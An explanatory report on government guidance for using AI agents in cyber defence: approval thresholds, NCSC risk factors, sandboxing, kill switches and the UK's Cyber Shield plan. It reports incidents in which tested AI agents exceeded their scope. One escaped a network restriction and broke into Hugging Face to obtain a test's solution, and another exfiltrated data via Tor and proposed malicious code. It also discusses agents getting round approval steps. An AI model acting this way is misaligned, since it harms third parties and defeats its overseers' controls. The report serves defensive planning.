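| Isolate a laptop that a surgeon is using in an operation | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Isolate 300 laptops | No | Yes, but slowly | No | No |
| Isolate the payment server | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Wipe a salesperson's laptop | Yes | No | Perhaps | No |

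An organisation could write this exception into its own policy by preapproving, for example, the isolation of up to three staff laptops per incident, and 20 an hour in total, when a sensor detects files being encrypted. The exception would exclude laptops whose isolation could endanger someone or stop an essential service. The IT helpdesk would need to be able to reconnect a laptop within, say, 15 minutes at any hour, and should test this, including at night and on weekends. The policy should name the person who approved the exception, to show that someone chose these settings rather than simply leaving the vendor's defaults in place.

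With the invented figures from the earlier ransomware example, sending a laptop isolation for approval costs an expected $3,600 and prevents $40 of damage. Over 100 such alerts, the strict reading would cost the organisation about $356,000 more than reading the second half of the rule as an exception. An auditor could still object that ASD never describes it as an exception, so the organisation should record its reasoning before an incident.

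For the payment server under the fast attack, even the more permissive reading of ASD's rule requires approval, although acting immediately had the lower expected cost. Like the Security Autonomy Matrix, the rule does not account for the harm of waiting, so the organisation might preapprove a smaller step, such as blocking one connection.

### Several playbooks at machine speed

When many attacks happen together, ASD expects AI to run playbooks in parallel "at machine speed", with "human oversight for high-impact decisions". Oversight could mean on-the-loop supervision, which is too slow for actions that take seconds. *ASD's new AI guidance* (Markowski, 2026) takes it to mean approval. Markowski runs a company that sells AI-assisted security monitoring and says it already works this way, so he has an interest in reading the guidance this way. But ASD's rule on high-impact actions supports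 his reading.

ASD adds that this is especially critical in AI-driven attacks, but it's unclear whether "this" refers to the fast response or to the human oversight. A faster attack makes it riskier to wait for a person, but an attacker who uses AI may also be better at deceiving the defending system, which strengthens the case for oversight.

Requiring approval limits the benefit of running playbooks in parallel because people can't review as many requests at once. Suppose 30 incidents start together and each playbook soon reaches a step that needs approval. If two analysts each spent 2.8 minutes per request, as in Bono's study, they would take 42 minutes to clear the queue, and the average request would wait about 22 minutes for a decision.

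The order of the queue then matters a lot. If five of the attacks did $20,000 of damage a minute and the other 25 did $200, reviewing them in random order would allow an average of about $2.35 million of damage before the decisions. Reviewing the five most damaging attacks first would reduce this to about $630,000. However, the AI system would have to estimate the damage correctly, and an attacker could create decoys that look urgent to delay review of the real attack.

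Playbooks that are harmless on their own can also cause harm in combination. A company with two login servers can operate without one of them for an hour. But if one playbook isolates the first server while another isolates the second because of a different incident, nobody can log in. Each playbook would have classified its own action as low-impact when it started.

A coordinating program could prevent this by requiring each playbook to reserve a group of linked systems before changing any of them. The second playbook would wait, and the program would reassess that playbook's action once the first server was offline. Isolating the last login server would then count as high-impact and require a person's approval. This slows the response slightly, but only when playbooks affect the same group.

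### Criticism and the agencies' later statements

Some readers took *Careful adoption* as advice to avoid agents. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* summarises it as advice to use the technology only "where strictly necessary". (The Five Eyes are the five allied countries behind the guidance.) That goes further than the text. The agencies suggest considering alternatives, including dropping repetitive work that has little value, but they restrict agents to low-risk tasks rather than to necessary ones. A legal update, Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*, more accurately calls the approach cautious. It suggests weighing the more than 100 recommendations against the pace of innovation and the organisation's tolerance for risk.

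The law firm Gilbert + Tobin had raised a more serious objection before the guidance appeared. It argued that defenders lose their speed advantage over attackers once a response needs human approval. It also saw possible legal risks in removing human oversight. The objection is persuasive for laptops, where delay does more harm than a mistaken response, though ASD's exception for preapproved actions largely answers it. The objection is weaker for important servers, because a mistake made quickly could do more damage there than a slow attack.

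Later statements from the agencies are more encouraging about AI in defence. On 22 June, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) urged leaders to reassess old trade-offs and use AI deliberately to strengthen defence, not only to improve efficiency. According to IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence*, the June edition of Australia's Information Security Manual also increasingly treats AI as something organisations should use for defence as well as secure.

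The closest thing to a reply is the Australian Signals Directorate's (2026) statement of 24 July on an incident at OpenAI. During a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the test's solution. OpenAI had deliberately left off its usual safeguards. ASD said agents could become a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders, but that their autonomy should increase only as confidence and assurance mature. It asks for approval of "high-impact or sensitive actions" and does not use the phrase "state-changing", which again suggests that ASD doesn't want a person to approve every small change.

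The incident supports caution about what an agent can access more than it supports frequent approval, because an agent that gets around a network restriction may also get around an approval step. ASD said in its annual threat report in October that new threats had emerged in recent weeks from the unintended actions of AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*.

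iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* describes a mandatory advisory for Australian government bodies to fix basic security first, such as by installing updates promptly. The accompanying ASD guidance leaves AI for cyber defence to the medium term. This order is sensible because an AI agent that isolates laptops quickly is a poor substitute for fixing the flaws that let attackers in.

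The criticism that the guidance is vague is stronger. Neither document specifies how many laptops count as a narrow scope, how quickly someone must be able to reverse an action or how much disruption makes it high-impact. The research company Forrester, which has a commercial interest in finding the official guidance incomplete, offers its own framework to fill in the detail. One step in Forrester's *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS* is to have a governance board, with members from security, legal, business and other departments, set the organisation's appetite for risk. The board would still have to choose the thresholds.

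The lack of a single threshold is defensible because one would suit few organisations. A laptop that a shop can spare for an hour may be essential in a hospital. The agencies also admit that methods for evaluating agents are immature. The UK's NCSC has since gone further by outlining a framework for estimating how risky a defensive action is, according to ITPro.

ASD's questions for vendors are more specific. It tells buyers to ask which technical controls define where the AI can't operate, what happens when the AI produces low-confidence outputs and how the product counters automation bias among analysts. It also tells them to ask for measured results from operational use instead of marketing claims. A Defender customer could, for example, ask Microsoft how many detections its 99% figure is based on.

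### Industrial systems and guidance from France

Edwards (2026) notes in *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* that CISA and its allies issued guidance in 2025 for critical infrastructure operators that use AI in operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment. The six agencies refer readers of *Careful adoption* to that guidance for help governing AI in such settings. In its own document, ASD urges particular care where AI can directly start actions in operational environments, and insists on human judgement where decisions could affect safety. An engineer can reconnect an isolated pump controller in seconds but can't undo a flood that happened while it was offline, so an operator applying ASD's three conditions would have to ask whether the physical effects, as well as the isolation, can be reversed.

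France's cyber security agency, ANSSI, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security also take a risk-based approach in their *Joint guidance on building trust in artificial intelligence*. They aim to support trusted AI systems and secure supply chains, and ask organisations to assess the risks of relying more heavily on AI and adopting LLMs quickly. For a SOC, one such risk is that a supplier's model fails or becomes unavailable during an attack. The more actions an agent takes alone, the more work falls to analysts when it stops, so a team that raises an agent's autonomy should also check that analysts can still do that work.

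## UK guidance: rating the risk of a defensive action

The joint guidance that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) co-signed in May 2026 leaves each organisation to decide which actions are high-impact. On 21 September the NCSC published *One does not simply defend agentically*, a blog post with a framework for making that judgement. In the post, Dave Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, also argues that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers.

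### Why defenders can't copy attackers

Chismon starts from a maxim he credits to the security researcher Halvar Flake, that attackers' problems are always technical while defenders' are always political. An attacker mostly faces technical problems, such as finding an exploit for a particular flaw, and can easily tell whether an attempt has worked. An AI agent can therefore try something, check the result and try again.

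Defence rarely gives such a clear signal. If a company tightens a firewall rule and nobody breaks in that month, the rule may have stopped an attack or there may have been no attack. Mistakes also do more damage, because defenders work on the live systems they are trying to protect. Chismon gives the examples of a patch that takes down the VPN and a firewall rule that breaks part of the business (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). He concludes that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it.

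Security teams already prepare extensively to avoid this kind of damage. According to ITPro, Chismon points out that penetration testers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, usually test an application before it goes live and leave the repairs to its developers. A company that sets up a SOC first agrees policies and legal terms, then copies data from its live systems to a separate platform for analysis. A faster AI model would do little to speed up those agreements.

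Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders* that attackers can't let an agent act freely either. If it scans the wrong target or leaves evidence behind, its operator could go to prison. That risk does constrain attackers, though less when the police can't reach them.

The obstacle is also more technical than Flake's maxim implies. A network manager may refuse a firewall change because nobody knows what it would break, and better analysis could show this. Chismon seems to agree, since he calls for research on proving that an action is safe.

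### Five factors

Under the framework, the risk of automating an action depends on the action's reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Martin's account lists these factors but does not define them or give a rule for combining them, so the questions and examples below are one plain reading.

| Factor | Question | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | How many people and systems does the action affect? | One laptop | Every laptop |
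| Impact | What does it do to them? | Slows web browsing | Cuts off the network |
| Criticality | How much does the organisation depend on them? | A training room | The payment server |
| Predictability | How sure is the team of what will happen? | Quarantining a copy of known malware | Patching an old program that nobody understands |
| Reversibility | How quickly and completely can someone undo it? | Removing a firewall rule | Wiping a disk |

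Predictability is different from detection accuracy. An agent can correctly detect that a server is open to attack but mispredict which other systems will fail when it closes the opening.

The lowest-risk actions often consist only of advice to a person, and Chismon suggests starting with tasks such as summarising reports about new threats. But advice is safe only if the reader catches its mistakes, and Bono's analysts often missed them.

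It would be a mistake to score each factor from 1 (safe) to 5 (dangerous) and use the average as a single rating, because the average can hide a severe risk. In the order of the table, isolating a surgeon's laptop during an operation might score 1, 5, 5, 1 and 1. Logging out everyone at an accounting firm might score 5, 2, 3, 2 and 1. Both actions average 2.6, but only the first could kill someone.

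It makes more sense to multiply, because the factors affect one another. A rough estimate of the harm is

$$\text{expected harm} = u \times n \times v \times t$$

Here *u* is the chance that the action has an unintended effect (predictability), *n* is the number of people or systems affected (reach), *v* is the harm to each of them per hour (impact and criticality) and *t* is the hours until someone undoes the action (reversibility). For an irreversible action, the total lasting loss replaces *n* times *v* times *t*. The formula is an illustration and not part of the NCSC's framework.

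### One firewall change

Suppose a wholesaler has an ordering server that 300 business customers connect to over the internet. The server accepts connections from any address, so attackers can reach it too. An AI agent proposes a firewall rule that would admit only addresses that appear in the last 90 days of traffic logs.

The rule would change one server, but its reach includes every customer. A blocked customer couldn't place orders, which is a serious impact, and the server is critical because most of the company's sales go through it. An engineer can remove the rule in a minute, but only after noticing a problem. Predictability is the hardest to rate because it depends on whether the logs include everyone who needs to connect.

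The most obvious danger is a mistake that blocks all 300 customers. If the chance of this is 1%, each blocked customer costs the company $100 an hour, and someone fixes the rule after an hour, the expected harm is 0.01 × 300 × $100 × 1, or $300. All the figures in this example are invented.

A less noticeable mistake could cost more. Suppose the rule blocks eight customers who each place one order a year, worth $5,000 in profit. They try once, fail and buy elsewhere, and nobody at the wholesaler notices. The company loses $40,000 in a year, because *t* is now a year instead of an hour.

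The company can reduce that loss by shortening *t*. If every blocked connection raised an alert, staff could admit a real customer within the hour and probably save the order. A safer start would be a month in logging mode, in which the firewall records the connections it would have blocked but lets them through.

### What traffic logs can prove

Chismon wants research into how to prove "deterministically", without relying on a model's guess, that supposedly low-risk actions really are low-risk. He suggests, for example, having AI analyse traffic logs to show conclusively that an organisation knows every route clients use to connect.

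Logs can prove that a connection happened. They are much weaker evidence that no other connection exists. If a client connects at random times, on average once every *T* days, the chance that it doesn't appear in *D* days of logs is

$$e^{-D/T}$$

| The client connects on average | Missing from 30 days of logs | Missing from 90 days | Missing from a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a week | 1% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
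| Once a month | 37% | 5% | Under 0.01% |
| Once a year | 92% | 78% | 37% |
| Once in five years | 98% | 95% | 82% |

The example's figure of eight assumes that ten of the wholesaler's customers order about once a year, since 90 days of logs would miss about eight of them. To have a 95% chance of seeing a given one of these customers, the company would need about three years of logs.

Some rare connections happen on a schedule. An auditor who connects once a year, in March, won't appear in logs from October to December but will appear in a full year of logs. A backup data centre that takes over only when the main one fails may not appear in the logs however many years they cover, and blocking it would do harm when the main centre is already down.

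Logs can't show connections that haven't happened yet. A new customer may sign up next week, or an existing one may move its software to another cloud provider and start connecting from a different address. The company could cover some of these cases by asking its sales team about new contracts and its customers for advance notice of changes, although this is slower than searching logs.

The company also can't tell from the logs which connections ought to exist. If an intruder has been using the server for two months, the logs will contain the intruder's address, and the agent's rule would admit it. Someone therefore has to check the addresses against those of known customers before the company uses them as an allowlist.

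### Proof from the software itself

Chismon's other example avoids some of these problems. AI might take apart a system's software and show exactly which network calls the software could make. This would reveal even a call made once in five years, because the instructions for it are in the code.

Such an analysis would be most useful for outgoing traffic. If it proved that the ordering server's software can contact only a payment company and a delivery company, a firewall could block all other outgoing connections without breaking that software. But the wholesaler couldn't use it to determine who may connect from outside, because its customers run their own software.

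Even for outgoing traffic, the code alone doesn't determine where a program will connect, because the program may read an address from a settings file or receive one from another computer while it runs. No method can work out the full behaviour of every possible program, which is a long-established result in computer science. An analysis can still be safe if it lists every call that it can't rule out. But the list may be too long to be useful, and the team would have to repeat the analysis after each software update.

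An LLM's claim to have found every call isn't a proof either. It would be better for the LLM to suggest an argument and for a conventional program to check each step by fixed rules. Some narrower questions are already easy to check this way. For example, a short program can check whether a proposed firewall rule blocks any address on the company's customer list, though not whether the list is complete.

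### The risk of leaving the server open

All five factors describe the danger of acting. Like the Security Autonomy Matrix, they leave out the harm of acting late or not at all.

Suppose the wholesaler's open server has a 2% chance each year of a break-in that would cost $5 million. The expected loss is $100,000 a year, so a rule that prevented most break-ins would be worth having even if it cost $40,000 in lost orders. A team that looked only at the five factors might reject the rule.

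But the rule isn't urgent. The expected loss from leaving the server open is about $270 a day, so waiting a week for a network manager's approval would cost about $1,900. If the manager recognised half of the eight missing customers, the wait would save $20,000 a year. Approval is clearly worth waiting for here, whereas in the earlier example of ransomware on a laptop, even 20 minutes was too long.

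The NCSC's factors are therefore better suited to changes that strengthen a system in advance than to containment during an attack. Much as the Australian guidance does, Krell recommends preapproving classes of low-risk, reversible actions with tested rollback. Krell also recommends requiring approval for changes with broad or uncertain effects. Under this approach, the wholesaler's agent could run its firewall rule in logging mode on its own, and the network manager would decide whether to enforce it.

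### The incidents of summer 2026

A month before Chismon's post, the NCSC published interim advice on all kinds of agents, after several AI models exceeded the scope of their tasks. In the best-known case, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July.

Another involved the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government. On 28 July its monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found it had proposed a malicious code change to a real open-source project. AISI declared a security incident and stopped all related evaluations.

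According to Martin, by late September models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

These tests measured how well models can attack, sometimes with the usual safeguards switched off, and AISI says its own conditions didn't reflect how the public uses such models. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often a commercial SOC agent would misbehave. But AISI's case does show that monitoring an agent has limits, because a team that responded within minutes was still too late to prevent the malicious proposal.

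On 4 August, the NCSC warned of unauthorised actions and what it called human-like deceptive behaviour, according to the UK Defence Journal's *UK cyber agency warns over frontier AI behaviour*. The interim advice followed on 20 August. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* notes that formal guidance will eventually replace it.

### The interim advice: autonomy first, then controls

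The NCSC tells organisations to decide how much autonomy an agent needs and how much risk they will accept before they choose any controls. The wholesaler's agent has to read logs and propose rules, but it doesn't need to change the firewall itself, because a week's delay does little harm. A company that chose controls first might have built an elaborate approval system around a permission it could simply have withheld.

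The next step is to write down what the agent may and may not do, including any "red lines" it must never cross. Its instructions should also cover when to stop and ask for approval. But the NCSC warns organisations not to rely on prompting alone, partly because agents can interpret instructions in unexpected ways. Turner explains that an agent can also lose an instruction during a long task, when the software compresses earlier text to make room for more. The NCSC suggests repeating critical instructions. For the wholesaler, a separate program that rejects any rule blocking a listed customer would be more reliable, because it works the same way however long the task runs.

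Organisations shouldn't depend entirely on the safeguards built into a model either. If a failure would do more harm than the organisation can accept, the NCSC suggests additional safeguards such as classifiers, which flag suspect inputs or outputs, and "deterministic provers". The program that checks the customer list would be a very simple deterministic prover.

The agent should always run in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what it can reach. The NCSC describes four levels of network restriction, from unrestricted access to no outside access with a locally hosted model. Many SOC agents couldn't work at the strictest level because they look up suspicious addresses in outside databases, though an agent that only reads the company's own traffic logs probably could. For agents that need some outside access, the NCSC recommends blocking all connections by default and allowing only those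 the agent needs.

A proxy, a program that passes on the agent's requests, can also add a password or key to each one so that the agent never holds it. An attacker who hijacks the agent then can't steal the password or key to use elsewhere. The attacker could still send harmful requests through the proxy, so the proxy has to check what each request would do.

The NCSC suggests that organisations may want to run early experiments in office hours, when more people can watch, and extend them to nights and weekends once the controls have worked. This suits the wholesaler, which would be wise to introduce its firewall rule on a weekday morning. It suits ransomware containment less well, since attackers usually strike outside business hours. A daytime trial may also be too easy a test, because it can miss the backups that many companies run at night. A backup job can look like ransomware because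 it reads and writes thousands of files. During the trial, a team could have the agent draft its night-time actions without carrying them out, while an on-call analyst handles real attacks.

Finally, an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent at once. Stopping the agent's own program may not be enough, so the NCSC also recommends ways to cut its network access and its connection to the model. Without the model, the agent can't plan another step, but a script it has already started could keep running, which is why its network access may need to be cut too. Stopping an agent doesn't undo changes it has already made, such as adding 40 firewall rules, so the team also needs a list of recent changes and a tested way to reverse them.

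### Cyber Shield

The NCSC has much larger ambitions for agents than this cautious advice suggests. It and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology are developing Cyber Shield, a national system of AI agents that would find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. "Red" agents would look for the weaknesses, and "blue" agents would defend the systems in real time.

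Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* lists six functions that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, set out for the agents. They would have to be reliable enough to make significant changes to live systems and have a secure way to cooperate. They would also discover and fix vulnerabilities, share what they learn between organisations, scan important ranges of UK internet addresses and take rapid national measures, such as blocking a malicious domain. According to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*, the scanning already exists in some form, but fully autonomous fixing of vulnerabilities doesn't.

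Under the plan, the organisations that own the systems would control the agents. But according to Computer Weekly, government bodies or regulators would also set some of the limits, and agents would run some operations on behalf of the UK as a whole. It is unclear who would prevail if a national operation conflicted with one organisation's rules. For example, a hospital might forbid agents from blocking a domain that its scanners depend on, when the national system has just classified that domain as malicious.

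Under the NCSC's framework, a national block on a domain is easy to reverse but has enormous reach, and the people who order it can't know what every organisation uses the domain for. Sharing detections carries a similar risk, because a false detection at one hospital could lead agents at hundreds of others to act on it. Each organisation's agent could reduce that risk by treating a shared detection as evidence and checking it against local exclusions before acting.

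The NCSC published the plan on 7 July without a timetable. It intends to test the agents first with defenders in government and critical sectors, then move towards systems that companies could sell more widely.

### Practitioners' doubts

The security specialists who spoke to Computer Weekly welcomed the aim but doubted that organisations were ready for it. Michael Adjej of Illumio said that old infrastructure and slow patching would prevent defence at machine speed. He also questioned whether public bodies could sustain the cost.

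Kevin Marriott of Immersive asked what would happen to the weaknesses the agents find. The UK Government reports that in its own trial of AI on public code, every finding still had to go through the usual process for fixing software, which supports his concern. That process can work, at least on a modest scale, since ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that two pilot schemes have helped identify and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities.

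Michael Jepson of CybaVerse argued that many break-ins start with weak passwords and poor configuration, which an AI agent might not flag. The events of the summer suggest that agents could flag at least some of these problems. If agents can break in by reusing exposed credentials, a red agent should be able to find the same credentials first. Jepson is more convincing when he says that some failures are failures of process. Even if an agent reports a leaked password, another will soon leak if the company's staff keep sharing passwords.

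### Where the UK plans stand

Chismon wrote in September that organisations can't yet rely on agentic defence and that making autonomous defensive actions safe enough is still an unsolved problem. He promised an "AI for Cyber Defence" problem book, a list of research questions for academics and companies to work on. The NCSC has since announced a new AI chapter in its research problem book. This chapter may be what he promised, although the title is different.

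The government has also announced a second phase of its trial on public code, which will add more departments and models and extend to code that isn't public. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised more use of frontier AI in defence and said the government would look at how organisations report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, told ITPro that the announcement contained no timetable and no new obligations for AI developers.

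Attackers have begun to use agents more widely. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* describes frameworks that began as legitimate testing tools and now let criminals run automated attacks cheaply. The security company Infrawatch found 10,848 services running such frameworks on 8,105 machines. Some of those may belong to legitimate testers, so the count is a better measure of the tools' availability than of the number of attacks.

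In its advice of 24 November on these frameworks, the NCSC said that agentic defence would eventually be the best answer but that the programmes would take time to mature. For now it puts basic security first, and its plan begins with finding out what an organisation has exposed to the internet. The wholesaler would also need to know this before giving an agent access to its firewall.
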